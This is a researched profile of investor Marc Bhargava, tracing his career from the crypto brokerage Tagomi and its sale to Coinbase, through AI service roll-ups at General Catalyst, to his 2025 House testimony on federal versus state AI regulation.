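# Marc Bhargava: his career from Tagomi to General Catalyst, and how he came to speak on AI policy

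## Education, early jobs, Tagomi and its sale to Coinbase

Marc Bhargava is a managing director at General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, which invests other people's money in young companies in return for a share of ownership. Before that he co-founded Tagomi, a brokerage for large cryptocurrency trades, which the crypto exchange Coinbase bought in 2020. On May 21, 2025, he testified to a US House subcommittee that was weighing federal and state rules for AI. His testimony is in the official transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026).

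### Harvard to Brainchild

Bhargava graduated from Harvard College in 2008 and received an MBA from Harvard Business School in 2016, according to his firm's biography of him, General Catalyst's *Marc Bhargava*. He began his career at the consultancy McKinsey & Company, advising energy trading companies, according to CogX's *Marc Bhargava*, a speaker biography from his Tagomi years. He also worked in private equity at Castanea Partners, a fund of about $1 billion, and led work on financial partnerships at Airbnb. Draftboard's *Marc Bhargava*, a profile on a networking site, lists his job titles as business analyst at McKinsey, associate at Castanea and business development at Airbnb. None of these biographies gives dates for the jobs. He presumably spent much of the time between his two degrees at McKinsey and Castanea, but it is unclear whether he worked at Airbnb before, during or after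 the MBA.

Bhargava's last job before Tagomi was director of investing at Brainchild Holdings, an investment company that held early stakes in consumer businesses such as Warby Parker and in blockchain projects such as Filecoin and Algorand. CogX credits him with co-leading investments there but does not specify which ones. In The Block's 2020 podcast interview *Marc Bhargava & Kevin Johnson, Tagomi*, he said he had invested at Brainchild with one other person in 2017 and had been an angel investor in crypto since 2015.

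### The gap in the market

Someone buying $500 of bitcoin can use any exchange and hardly notice the price, but a $10 million order uses up the offers at an exchange's best price and has to fill the rest at higher prices. Traders call this added cost slippage. In 2017 and 2018, the remaining offers were spread across dozens of other exchanges, each with its own accounts and prices.

Customers usually got around this by calling an over-the-counter desk, a dealer that arranges large trades privately. The desk trades as a principal, selling the customer its own coins at a price it sets and profiting from a markup the customer does not see. An agency broker instead finds the coins on the customer's behalf, passes on the price it got and charges a stated fee.

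Bhargava told The Block that he and Jennifer Campbell, then at the venture firm Union Square Ventures, spent more than six months of 2017 looking for a crypto agency broker to invest in. Investors with a Wall Street background kept asking them where a dealer had bought its coins and at what markup. They found no company to back. A trader named Chase Lochmiller sent them to his former boss, Greg Tusar, for advice on whom to choose, and Bhargava, Campbell and Tusar started Tagomi in early 2018.

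This is a founder's account of his own company, so he has probably tidied it somewhat. The gap seems to have been real, though it was closing. By the day Tagomi opened, Coinbase had announced that it too would act as an agency broker for large clients, as The Block's *Peter Thiel-backed crypto broker, Tagomi, went live today* noted.

Tusar had been global head of electronic trading at Goldman Sachs, and Campbell had spent two years on the investment team at Union Square. In January 2019, when the company had 14 people, Markets Media's *Tagomi Brings Agency to Crypto* (2019) listed Campbell as chief executive, Tusar as chief technology officer and Bhargava as president. Campbell and Tusar later became co-chief executives, while Bhargava stayed president throughout. No source describes his daily work, but he often spoke to the press about clients, strategy and regulators.

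### How one order went through

Suppose a fund wants to buy 300 bitcoin. The prices below are invented, but the fee is the top of the range Bhargava quoted in January 2020.

Tagomi's staff first use price data from several exchanges to show the fund where and how fast to trade. The trade may use one venue or many and take a few hours or a few days. Tagomi's software has already pooled the offers of exchanges and dealers into a single order book, so the fund sees one market. The software then splits the order and sends each piece to the venue with the best price for it.

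| Venue | Bitcoin | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange A | 100 | $8,000 | $800,000 |
| Exchange B | 100 | $8,005 | $800,500 |
| Dealer C | 100 | $8,010 | $801,000 |
| Total | 300 | $8,005 (average) | $2,401,500 |

Tagomi adds a fee of 10 basis points, or 0.1%, which comes to $2,401.50. The fund pays about $2,403,900 in all.

If the fund had gone to Exchange A alone, it would have bought 100 coins at $8,000 each, the next 100 at perhaps $8,020 and the last 100 at $8,060, for a total of $2,408,000 before the exchange's fee. A desk trading as principal might have quoted a flat $8,030 a coin, for a total of $2,409,000, and the fund would never have learned that the desk paid $8,005 a coin.

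The trade then settles. The fund's cash leaves its account at Tagomi, and the coins arrive there or go to an outside custodian if the fund prefers one. Finally, a report shows where each piece traded and what it cost in fees. Tagomi puts none of its own money into the trade. "We are never acting as principal on our client transactions," Tusar told Markets Media.

According to General Catalyst's biography, Bhargava's work as a founder emphasized "new fintech, AI, and crypto technologies", and he described it to Congress in similar terms. But accounts of Tagomi from 2018 to 2020 don't mention AI. They describe algorithms that decide where and when to place an order, which electronic trading desks had already used for years.

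### From broker to prime broker

Tagomi started with order routing but aimed to become a prime broker, a single firm that provides large investors with services such as trading, custody, financing and reporting. Bhargava took as his model Interactive Brokers, an electronic broker that serves both hedge funds and full-time individual traders. By January 2020 Tagomi had 22 staff and connections to ten exchanges and four market makers (firms that offer to buy and sell at quoted prices). It also lent cash and coins, which let clients trade with borrowed money or bet on a fall in price.

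Tagomi's low trading revenue explains its emphasis on lending. The company charged 5 to 10 basis points on a trade. In November 2019 it was handling $10 million to $20 million of trades a week, and around the end of February 2020 Bhargava told Finance Magnates that it was now handling that much in a day. Even at the higher volume, fees would come to between $5,000 and $20,000 a day, which is little for a company of 22 people, and Tagomi had to pay the exchanges out of that. Bhargava told The Block that cheap trading was "our user acquisition strategy" and that the better margins were in credit.

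Tagomi raised $16 million in 2018 from backers including Digital Currency Group and SV Angel, and went live that December. Bhargava has also dated the launch to the first half of 2019, perhaps counting from when business picked up. Shen (2019), in *Peter Thiel-Backed Crypto Brokerage Tagomi Just Got Its BitLicense*, reported a further $12 million and put the total at $27.5 million, with Paradigm, Pantera Capital and Peter Thiel's Founders Fund among the investors.

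Tagomi's customers differed somewhat from those its founders had planned for. In the January 2020 interview, Bhargava said he had expected family offices and big asset managers, and called them disappointing. He thought many had come for the hype, though he acknowledged that those looking for real uses of crypto were not finding many. He had also expected exchange-traded bitcoin funds, which would need a broker like Tagomi, to arrive sooner. Several institutions had set up committees to study bitcoin, but the committees disappeared when the price crashed. Bhargava did not believe the technical reasons they gave: "You saw the price crash, and no one wants to advocate for it".

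Crypto hedge funds filled the gap, followed by quantitative funds once Tagomi offered borrowing. Kevin Johnson, the chief operating officer, said that many of the largest crypto funds on the platform were also investors in Tagomi, and Bhargava named Paradigm, Pantera and Multicoin as funds that had both invested in the company and used its platform. Their business is weaker evidence of demand than business from funds with no stake in Tagomi would be.

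### Licences, state by state

A company that moves money for customers in the United States generally needs a money transmitter licence from each state where it does so. New York requires companies doing business in virtual currency to hold a BitLicense in addition to its money transmitter licence. The Block's *Brokerage firm Tagomi receives coveted Bitlicense* explained that a company needs a BitLicense to hold coins for other people or to buy and sell them as a customer business.

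Tagomi received both on March 27, 2019, about seven months after applying. During that time, the state's Department of Financial Services asked about its cybersecurity and defences against money laundering. The approval covered money transmission, trade routing and order execution for coins that are not securities, including bitcoin and ether. Tusar told Shen that a backlog of New York clients had been waiting for the approval. Two weeks later, the department publicly refused both licences to an exchange based in Washington State, citing flaws in its compliance programme, according to Jones Day's *NYDFS Rejects Cryptocurrency Exchange License Applications, Citing Compliance Program Flaws* (2019).

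Sources disagree on where Tagomi came in the order of BitLicense approvals. Bhargava later called it the 17th company to get one, and The Block counted 14. The department's release, reproduced in full in Mondo Visione's *New York State Department of Financial Services Advances New York's Thriving Virtual* (2019), gives the number of companies approved since 2015 as 18.

The company was a registered money-transfer business in 14 states in January 2019 and held licences in more than 30 by early 2020. It had also applied to become a broker-dealer, which would have let it trade tokens that count as securities. There is no record of whether that application succeeded, but a year later Johnson listed only the money-services registration and the state licences.

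Bhargava told Finance Magnates that the biggest problem was less regulation itself than "standardizing regulation". Tagomi had applied state by state, and a single state might have one body in charge of trading and another in charge of lending. He recalled that when he met the Hong Kong regulator, its officials wanted to know what Britain and the United States were thinking, and Tagomi ended up as a go-between. He said the company had spent the past year arguing for common standards in the US and globally. In 2025 he cited this experience to argue against state-by-state rules for AI.

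The 2020 interviews complicate the lesson, though. In the same conversation, Campbell credited early meetings with regulators for the company's getting some of its licences "so quickly". Johnson, asked about competitors, pointed out that some of them had no licences, so the paperwork that slowed Tagomi down also set it apart. Bhargava expected national rules to keep exchanges from merging across borders, which would leave the world market in pieces, and he described joining up those pieces as "a lot of what we offer". Neither Tagomi nor Bhargava appears to have published a figure for how much money the differing rules cost the company.

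### Libra

In late February 2020 Tagomi became the 22nd member of the Libra Association, the group of companies behind a global digital currency that Facebook had proposed the year before. Campbell was to represent Tagomi in the association. Finance Magnates reported that members were expected to contribute at least $10 million each. That would have been more than a third of what Tagomi had raised, and it is unclear whether Tagomi paid.

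Bhargava was already enthusiastic about Libra a month earlier, when he told The Block that payments were one of the top three uses that could bring crypto to a mass public, that Facebook had the users to make it happen, and that the launch would probably be delayed until 2021. He did not think regulators would stop it, given the resources Facebook could devote to dealing with them. Mastercard and others had by then left the Libra association, some over regulatory worries. Bhargava said that the project was early and that some of them might return. Libra, later renamed Diem, never launched.

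Bhargava told Finance Magnates that Tagomi's founders had been wrong about which big institutions would enter crypto first. They had expected banks such as Goldman Sachs, but it was technology companies such as Facebook.

### The sale to Coinbase

Rumours that Coinbase was buying Tagomi for $150 million circulated in November 2019, and Coinbase's head of communications denied them. Coinbase announced the purchase on May 27, 2020, without giving a price. Roberts (2020), in *Coinbase acquires crypto trading firm Tagomi in all-stock deal*, cited two anonymous sources. One, close to the deal, said that Coinbase was paying entirely in its own stock, which was not yet publicly traded, and that $150 million was a significant overstatement. The other, familiar with Tagomi, put the price near $100 million and said Coinbase had outbid its rival Binance.

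The sale still needed regulators' approval, as Latham & Watkins, Tagomi's law firm, noted at the time. The Block's *Coinbase shakes up the crypto prime broker race* expected it to close at the end of the year. It closed on July 31, 2020, and the price in the accounts is well below either press figure. In its annual report for 2021, Coinbase recorded total consideration of $41.8 million:

| Form of payment | Amount |
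|---|---|
| Coinbase common stock | $30.6 million |
| Replacement of Tagomi options and warrants | $0.8 million |
| Cash | $1.9 million |
| Settlement of a pre-existing receivable | $8.5 million |

The last line records a receivable, which is money owed to a company. In takeover accounts, such an entry normally means that the target already owed the buyer that sum and the purchase cancelled the debt. If so, Tagomi's owners received about $33.3 million, compared with the roughly $27.5 million investors had put in, a modest gain for a company two and a half years old.

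A third figure, $77.2 million, circulates. *Coinbase's SEC filing reveals new details about its acquisitions* (The Block, 2021) gave it as Tagomi's valuation, alongside the $41.8 million that Coinbase paid. The $77.2 million is the total of the assets Coinbase took over, including $19.8 million of customers' money. The purchase price is that total minus the $35.4 million of liabilities Coinbase also took on.

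The $100 million figure may have come from a higher valuation of the Coinbase stock. Coinbase was still private, so its shares had no agreed market price. They sold privately for an average of $28.83 in 2020 and $343.58 in the first quarter of 2021, just before Coinbase listed on the Nasdaq, according to Renaissance Capital's *Cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase discloses registered shares* (2021). A seller who took $30.6 million of stock at the 2020 price and kept all of it would have held roughly $365 million by then. That rise came too late to explain what a source said in May 2020, but the source could have valued the shares much higher than the accountants did. The figure could also include pay packages for staff who stayed on, which buyers often book separately from the price. No documents support either explanation, and Bhargava's own share of the proceeds is not public.

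In its accounts, Coinbase valued Tagomi's trading platform at $6.6 million, its customer relationships at $400,000 and its money transmitter licences at $350,000. It recorded another $22.5 million as goodwill, the part of the price not attributed to identifiable assets. The figure for licences reflects what they were worth to Coinbase, which had its own, and doesn't show what Tagomi had spent to get them.

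Emilie Choi, Coinbase's chief operating officer, told Roberts that Tagomi would at first run as a separate brand and would probably merge eventually into Coinbase Pro, the exchange's service for professional traders. In its announcement, quoted in Finance Magnates' *Coinbase Buys Tagomi to Boost Institutional Trading*, Coinbase promised custody, professional trading and prime brokerage on one platform. The product for institutions is now called Coinbase Prime. General Catalyst's biography of Bhargava says Tagomi "is now Coinbase Prime", which is a slight simplification, since the plan was to combine Tagomi's technology with Coinbase's existing custody and trading services.

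Bhargava's own time at Coinbase is barely documented. Tusar and Campbell both told Roberts that they planned to stay on after the sale, but Roberts's article does not mention Bhargava's plans. Two profile sites, Draftboard and NFX's *Investing Profile*, list a job in "Business Operations and Strategy" at Coinbase. The NFX profile marks all his posts as current, including Tagomi, so it cannot be used to date any of them. No filing, announcement or press report confirms the job or describes what he did in it. General Catalyst's biography omits it, and so did his opening statement to Congress, which went straight from selling his company to investing. If he did work there, he is very unlikely to have started before the sale closed at the end of July 2020, and there is no record of when he left.

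## Investing at General Catalyst: buying service firms and automating them

From 2020 to 2022 Bhargava invested his own money in startups, including the corporate-card company Ramp, the legal software maker Harvey AI and the prediction market Polymarket, according to Sourcery's interview notes, *Inside General Catalyst’s $1.5B AI Roll-Up Engine*. He then joined General Catalyst, probably in late 2022 or in 2023. Neither he nor the firm appears to have published a date, but in Cognitive Revolution's *The Revolution in Services*, a podcast released in August 2025, he said he was in his third year there. His first post at the firm is unknown, as is the date he became managing director, but he had that title by the May 2025 hearing.

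Bhargava came to General Catalyst as a crypto founder, but his biography there now lists early-stage crypto third among his interests. The first is teams that buy service and software businesses and automate them, and the second is AI for bookkeeping, accounting and insurance. Sourcery credits him with leading 14 of the firm's investments. Most are in AI companies, such as the voice-model developer Cartesia and the robotics company Physical Intelligence.

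His personal investments through a family office overlap with the firm's. He invested early in Together AI and in Windsurf, a coding tool formerly called Codeium, and brought both companies to General Catalyst. He and the firm both own shares in Ramp. How the firm handles such overlaps is not public.

Bhargava is best known for his work on the Creation strategy, General Catalyst's programme for starting companies and for buying and transforming existing ones. According to his biography, he leads it, but he told Congress "I colead our creation strategy", without naming the other leader. The biography is undated, so he may have taken sole charge later, or he may use "lead" and "colead" loosely.

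When General Catalyst raised about $8 billion in October 2024, its chief executive, Hemant Taneja, told Fortune (2024) that about $1.5 billion was for the Creation strategy. Sourcery describes all $1.5 billion as money for AI roll-ups and mentions investments of $100–150 million, apparently per company. At that size, the money would pay for 10 to 15 companies, and by mid-2025 Bhargava counted eight. But the Creation strategy also includes companies that don't buy service firms, such as Hippocratic AI, which makes an AI nurse, so the amount for roll-ups is probably smaller.

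### How an AI roll-up works

In an AI roll-up, investors buy many small service businesses, join them under one company and automate part of their work with AI. Bhargava went through the steps with the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz.

His team began with 70 kinds of service business and looked for those in which existing AI could do at least 30% of the work. Ten passed. Plumbing and roofing failed because most of the work is physical. Advertising agencies failed because their clients often use several agencies at once and could drop one at the first mistake. Bhargava wants customers on long contracts, who will tolerate six months or a year of early problems.

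General Catalyst then helps assemble a founding team. It pairs engineers who have applied AI at companies such as Ramp or Scale AI with people who know the trade and have bought businesses before. A first round of funding pays for software and a search for pilot customers. The founders shadow the customers' staff, list their tasks and the hours each one takes, and work out which tasks AI could do. Most of these tasks are answering customers, drafting emails and presentations, or filling in forms. More recently, some have involved judgement, such as suggesting a price for an insurance policy.

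If the pilots go well, a second funding round pays to buy a service firm, often one of the pilot customers. The owner takes part of the sale price, 30% in Bhargava's example, as shares in the new company. The company then adds its software to the staff's existing routines. The manager of a homeowners' association, which runs the shared property of a housing development, can still email a request for a board presentation, but an AI agent now writes the first draft. If profits rise, they help pay for the next firm. Bhargava calls the result a compounder, a term investors use for companies such as Danaher and Constellation Software, which have grown this way for years.

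Bhargava prefers buying service firms to selling them software, though selling would be much simpler. He says that accountants and call centres are scattered across the country and spend little on software, and that those who like a pilot often have no engineers to install the full product. Buying a firm also brings in its customers, its data for training models and quick feedback on what works. Labenz also suggested that a law firm that bills by the hour loses income when software saves hours, unless one company owns both the software and the law firm. Bhargava agreed that the business "really now is about selling work".

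### What automation does to the margin

Service firms typically keep 5–10% of revenue as EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. Bhargava thinks automating at least half of the work could raise that to 30–40% in some cases. He aims to double the revenue of a firm he buys in three years while its costs rise by 20%, mainly for software and engineers.

A hypothetical firm has $10 million of revenue and $9 million of costs, and its staff spend every hour AI saves them on new, paying customers. If AI does 30% of the work, each job takes the staff 70% as long as before, so they can handle 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43, times as much work. If AI does half, they can handle twice as much.

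| Case | Revenue | Costs | Profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | $10.0m | $9.0m | $1.0m | 10% |
| 30% of work automated | $14.3m | $10.8m | $3.5m | 24% |
| 50% of work automated | $20.0m | $10.8m | $9.2m | 46% |
| Any automation, no new customers | $10.0m | $10.8m | −$0.8m | −8% |

On these assumptions, reaching Bhargava's revenue target with the same staff takes 50%, not the 30% that gets an industry onto his list. The last row shows the main risk, since the software and engineers cost the same whether or not customers come.

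Bhargava also told Labenz that existing clients would get two or three times as much work for the same price, and that the firms could take on two or three times as many clients. The same saved hours can't go to both, and only the extra clients raise revenue. He doesn't expect competition to push prices down, because he thinks customers who get more for their money will stay. But rivals can use the same AI models, and Mascarenhas and Holmes report in *Microsoft’s Former Deals Chief to Join AI Roll-Ups Rush* that investors such as Thrive Capital and 8VC are funding similar roll-ups. Their customers could ask for the savings as a discount.

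Other investors doubt that better margins would make these companies as valuable as software companies. Buyers usually pay more for a dollar of software profit than for a dollar of service profit, and roll-up investors hope to earn the difference. Air Street Press' *The AI rollup mirage and the risk of repeating old mistakes* argues that the gap exists for good reasons, including different constraints and customer relationships, and that roll-ups are at best "tech‑enabled private equity". Benaich and Mrkšić (2025) also disagree with these investors in *‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies*. Nathan Benaich founded the investment firm Air Street Capital, and Nikola Mrkšić runs PolyAI, which sells AI voice agents, so both would rather see service firms buy software than be acquired by roll-up investors.

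### The shares he gave Congress

At the hearing, Representative Cliff Bentz asked the witnesses how best to fund AI. Bhargava defended the current spending by saying, without naming a source, that AI could already automate 80% of bookkeeping, 20% of advanced accounting and 50% of some call-centre work, according to the transcript published by the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

On the podcast that summer, he linked two of the figures to companies in General Catalyst's portfolio. The 80% came from Kick, a bookkeeping company whose investment he had led. For call centres, he cited Crescendo and now gave a range of 50–70%. He did not give a source for the 20% in either place. Then, in August, General Catalyst's *The Future of Services* (2025) credited Crescendo with fully automating more than 80% of customer interactions.

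Crescendo's software may have improved between May and August, but the figures probably also measure different things. Simple calls are common and short, so a system could handle 80% of calls but save only half of the staff's hours, and profit depends on the hours. None of the figures comes with an error rate or a measurement method, so they are best read as company estimates. Bhargava said the models improve every three to six months, and the shares that are technically possible have very likely risen since, but it is still unclear how much labour the companies save in practice.

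### Results so far

Long Lake, founded in 2023, is the largest case. General Catalyst led its first funding round. By August 2025 Long Lake had bought 18 businesses in residential, business and infrastructure services, and the firm reported that AI had made staff in homeowners'-association management 25–30% more productive. That is equivalent to automating 20–23% of their work, which is below Bhargava's threshold. If the invented firm above had the same productivity gain and the same 20% rise in costs, its margin would rise from 10% to 14–17%, still far below 30–40%.

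On May 4, 2026, Long Lake agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT) for about $6.3 billion in cash, 60% above the previous closing share price, according to Bloomberg's *General Catalyst’s Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026). Amex GBT is the world's largest business travel agency, as Business Travel News noted, and already sells its own software. It is very unlike the small local firms that Bhargava says cannot automate without help. Reuters' *Long Lake to buy AmEx corporate travel platform for $6.3 billion* called the purchase a bet that AI can reshape the sector. The companies expected to close the deal in the second half of 2026, and it is unclear whether they have.

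Less is known about Titan MSP, which runs computer systems for other businesses. It bought RFA, an IT provider for financial companies, and General Catalyst reported that Titan's AI tools cut the time to set up a new user from weeks to minutes. Much of that time may have been spent waiting, so the saving in labour could be small. General Catalyst gave no profit figure for Titan, and no results from 2026 appear to be public.

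Dwelly, which buys property management agencies in Britain, comes closer to testing the margin claim. General Catalyst reported that Dwelly had bought six agencies and doubled EBITDA margins at those using all its technology. The firm did not say how many agencies that was or what their margins had been, and a doubling from 5%, for example, would reach only 10%. Sourcery also mentions portfolio companies that reached $100 million of EBITDA in under two years. A company can reach that figure partly by buying firms that are already profitable, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

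Nearly all these results come from General Catalyst, which profits if the companies do well. Bhargava said openly that he gives interviews to attract founders and to persuade owners to sell to a roll-up rather than a private equity firm.

### The difference from private equity

Private equity firms have bought accounting firms and IT providers for years. Bhargava says they borrow much of the price, cut overlapping staff to pay the interest, and sell within three to five years. He offers owners a deal that keeps the same management, uses little or no debt, and relies on growth instead of cuts. Owners also get shares in a company that plans to go public and keep buying firms.

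This distinction depends heavily on growth. Without growth, the invented firm would have to cut its costs from $9 million to $6.5 million to reach a 35% margin. Because most of its costs are wages, that would mean many redundancies. Bhargava told Labenz that staff believe his promise partly because there are no interest payments to force cuts.

The travel deal makes that harder to maintain. The price is more than four times the $1.5 billion set aside for the whole Creation strategy, and Paul Hastings (2026), a law firm, announced that it was representing the deal's "financing sources", a term that normally means lenders. Bhargava had said that the roll-ups generally avoided debt, "especially in these early transactions", so he had not ruled out borrowing. But if Long Lake borrows heavily, it will face the pressure he described. Skift's *Amex GBT to Be Acquired by General Catalyst-Backed Long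 Lake* already calls Long Lake a private equity firm.

### Jobs, errors and mergers

Bhargava told Congress that automation frees people for harder tasks. Labenz liked the investment strategy but could not see how employment would hold up. He asked whether anyone would want ten times as much accounting if AI soon did 90% of an accountant's tasks. Bhargava replied that accountants are retiring faster than new ones arrive, and that many top firms could take on 50–100% more clients if they had the staff. He added that accountants could give small businesses financial advice they don't get now. He also pointed to Ramp, where salespeople became two or three times as effective and the company wanted more of them.

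Ramp is weak evidence about demand for accounting, because a growing company can nearly always use more sales, but most businesses need only one set of accounts. Crescendo is better evidence of unmet demand. Its system tripled the number of resolved calls in a week at a regional telecom company, and General Catalyst attributed this to customers having previously given up calling because of busy signals and long waits.

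Even so, a roll-up can keep all its staff and still eliminate jobs elsewhere. Eudia, a legal company in the portfolio, bought the legal services provider Johnson Hana and its team of more than 300 in July 2025. Eudia offers large companies a way to spend less on outside law firms, which will need fewer lawyers if it succeeds. Labenz guessed that only 10–20% of local service firms would ever join a roll-up and that most of the others would fail. Bhargava thought a majority could join. He accepted that new technology destroys some jobs but expected a larger economy to create others. General Catalyst's account of its results doesn't include staff counts from before and after each purchase, which would help settle part of the argument.

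Fixing poor output could also take up the time that AI saves. Loizos (2025) questioned the roll-up strategy in *The AI services transformation may be harder than VCs think*. According to AllMind's summary of the article, the problem is "workslop", AI output that looks finished but that colleagues have to repair. Suppose AI does half the work at the invented firm, but checking and fixing takes a quarter of the time those tasks used to take. The staff can then handle 1.6 times as much work instead of twice as much, and the margin falls from 46% to about 33%. If checking and fixing takes half the time, the margin is 19%. Bhargava had told Labenz that the automation was "not always a 100% smooth". His precautions were to keep people in the process, avoid tasks that models do worse than humans, and choose customers who are slow to leave.

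The acquired firms also have to be combined. When Labenz said that most acquisitions fail to deliver what was promised, Bhargava agreed that this was "the hardest part of what we do". He relies on founders who have bought companies before, and on employees of the first firm to reassure those of the next. He also cited Facebook's purchase of Instagram and Google's of YouTube, but each of those was a single fast-growing product, which is a poor comparison for dozens of small firms with their own staff, clients and habits.

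His better argument is that ten IT firms, or ten property managers, do such similar work that one set of software suits them all. This fits Dwelly well but Long Lake less well, since Long Lake already works in several trades and has now agreed to buy a travel agency. Buying is also fast elsewhere at General Catalyst, which in June 2026 led a $225 million investment in Beacon, a company that buys about one small software company a week (Dina, 2026, *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up*). There is no sign that Bhargava worked on that deal.

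## How he came to testify to Congress, and what he proposed

Bhargava spoke to Congress "on behalf of GC" (General Catalyst), which had been working on AI policy for at least a year and a half by then. In November 2023 the firm was among the first to sign voluntary commitments on responsible AI from Responsible Innovation Labs, a group chaired by General Catalyst's chief executive, Hemant Taneja. Nearly three dozen venture capital firms signed, according to the news site MeriTalk. At a Washington Post event, Taneja said the matter was "less about regulation" than about self-regulation and trust. He expected some regulation but wanted it to come slowly and to apply more to the uses of AI than to the underlying technology.

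Teresa Carlson, who had built Amazon's cloud business for governments, spoke for the firm at a Senate forum on AI and national security that December. Carlson (2023) said in *Teresa Carlson, General Catalyst Speaker Statement* that the large technology companies already had a seat at the table and startups needed one too. She asked for uniform AI rules among allied countries but did not mention American states.

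They came up in September 2024, when the firm launched the General Catalyst Institute, a policy arm for dealing with governments, with Carlson as president. She said at the launch that if "every state starts regulating" and every country takes its own approach, "you are gradually stomping out the innovation". In Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview* (2024), she also warned against too little regulation. She recalled that facial recognition had advanced faster than the rules while she was at Amazon, and that the company had to stop and ask the government for standards. Bhargava made both points to Congress eight months later.

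He told the subcommittee that the firm had launched the Institute partly "to be a resource for hearings just like today's", so the Institute may well have arranged his appearance. General Catalyst lists his testimony among the Institute's work on AI, along with a letter to the White House and a study of the technical standards under the European Union's AI Act.

No public document appears to show who chose him as a witness. The majority party usually invites most of the witnesses at a House hearing and the minority invites one. R Street Institute's preview of the hearing, *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory ‘squeeze’ on AI innovation*, mentions one witness for the Democrats, evidently Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. If so, the Republicans probably invited Bhargava, whose experience as a founder applying for licences state by state would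 have suited their theme.

### The hearing and the moratorium

The Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade met on May 21, 2025, under its Republican chairman, Gus Bilirakis. The other witnesses were Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In a memo, the Republican staff had posed three questions, about state AI laws, the EU's AI Act and competition with China. The first question, how far "a patchwork of state-level AI laws" was undermining American competitiveness, presupposed that the laws were doing some damage.

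Critics call the differing AI laws of US states a patchwork. Representative John Joyce, a Republican, said that over 1,000 AI bills had appeared across the country since January, though most state bills never become law. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers, but the two parties disagreed about the remedy.

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. Congress can replace the states' rules with national ones, or it can stop the states first and write national rules later. House Republicans had chosen the second course. Their proposed moratorium would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to IAPP's *House commerce committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. It exempted laws that promote the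 adoption of AI. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had chaired the House's AI task force, said at the hearing that states could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, as long as those laws did not single out AI.

The full Energy and Commerce Committee had approved the moratorium a week before the hearing, by 29 votes to 24, as part of a large budget bill. Republicans had first voted down an amendment to remove it by Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, as Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) reported. Supporters said a pause would give Congress time to write a single national law, while opponents pointed out that there was no such law to replace the states' laws. The moratorium was still in the bill at the time of the hearing, and members spent much of the morning arguing about it. The Senate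 removed it on July 1.

### His argument

Bhargava began by warning that premature or inflexible rules could push AI development abroad and weaken the economy and national security. He also warned that a complete lack of guardrails could do real harm to society and make the public lose trust in AI. He wanted a federal framework that protects safety and basic rights while leaving room for investment.

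In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Marc Bhargava* (2025), he called regulatory certainty at the federal level "the single-most important variable". He cited the early web as a precedent, writing that states had passed a patchwork of laws on privacy and fraud until Congress adopted the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and gave the internet a national framework to grow in. The comparison is loose. The act dealt mainly with competition among telephone and cable companies, and its best-known internet provision, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what users post. The act did not set general national rules on online privacy or fraud.

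Startups were central to his case. He told Representative Russ Fulcher that the United States leads in AI "thanks to our startups, not to Big Tech", and reminded him how few people had heard of OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He said the largest companies can cope with state-by-state rules because they have "buildings full of lawyers", but a startup can't. When Representative Thomas Kean asked what a patchwork of state rules does in practice, Bhargava cited Tagomi's trouble competing with a larger company across many states.

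The argument is strongest when it is about fixed costs. If complying with one state's AI law took $20,000 of legal work a year, whatever the size of the company, complying with twenty such laws would cost $400,000. That is a tenth of the budget of a startup that spends $4 million a year, but negligible for Google. A single federal law that cost three times as much to comply with as one state law would still cost the startup only $60,000. Bhargava gave no such figures. The saving would be smaller if states copied one another's laws, since the work done for one state would cover much of the work needed for the next.

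The saving also depends on the federal law preempting, or replacing, the state laws. If Congress left the state laws in place, the startup in the example would have to comply with 21 laws. Bhargava never used the word "preemption", but he told Representative Laurel Lee that the framework should come from "the Federal Government, not the State governments".

He also argued that the technology moves too fast for detailed rules. He told Kean that Congress should instead write guidelines about process, such as how a company discloses its data sources and how it trains and tests a model. This is sensible up to a point, because a rule that requires testing is more likely to outlast the models it was written for than a rule about a particular technique. He told Joyce that the states lack the capacity to keep up with all the new models. But he acknowledged that they were regulating partly because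 the federal government "has not stepped up".

In his most specific request for legislation, he asked Congress to turn the 2024 report of the House's bipartisan AI task force into policy. That left many details open because, according to Pallone's opening statement, the report offered broad concepts rather than worked-out laws and recommended a study of preemption.

### Four recommendations and four checks

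Bhargava's statement ended with four recommendations:

1. Investors should demand transparency, steps to reduce bias, and ethical standards from a company before it reaches product-market fit, the point at which a product has found steady demand.
2. Companies should adopt model cards, algorithmic audits and red-teaming early, as "an industry best practice". A model card is a short standard document stating an AI model's purpose, limits, data and test results. An algorithmic audit examines a system for problems such as errors or bias, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system do harm or fail.
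3. Industry, academia and civil society should join the government in creating standards and stress-testing AI systems.
4. The government should support AI with regulatory sandboxes, pilot programmes and public money for research. In a regulatory sandbox, a company may use a new product in a supervised trial while regulators watch the results.

Bhargava does not ask for a federal law in any of these, which is odd because the statement puts federal certainty first. He described what such a law might contain only in his answers to questions. Bilirakis asked how General Catalyst deals with the risks of AI, and Bhargava described four checks that he said the firm makes on every AI company before investing. When Lee asked about disclosure later in the hearing, Bhargava proposed federal frameworks on the same four subjects.

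| Subject | Check before investing | Proposal to Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How the company collects and filters its training data | Disclose how the data was gathered |
| Training | The systems in which the company trains its models | Report how the company trains and evaluates them |
| Outputs | Stress tests of what the models produce | Tests by people and by other companies' AI models |
| Possible harms | The founder's written account of what could go wrong | A written account from every company, including startups |

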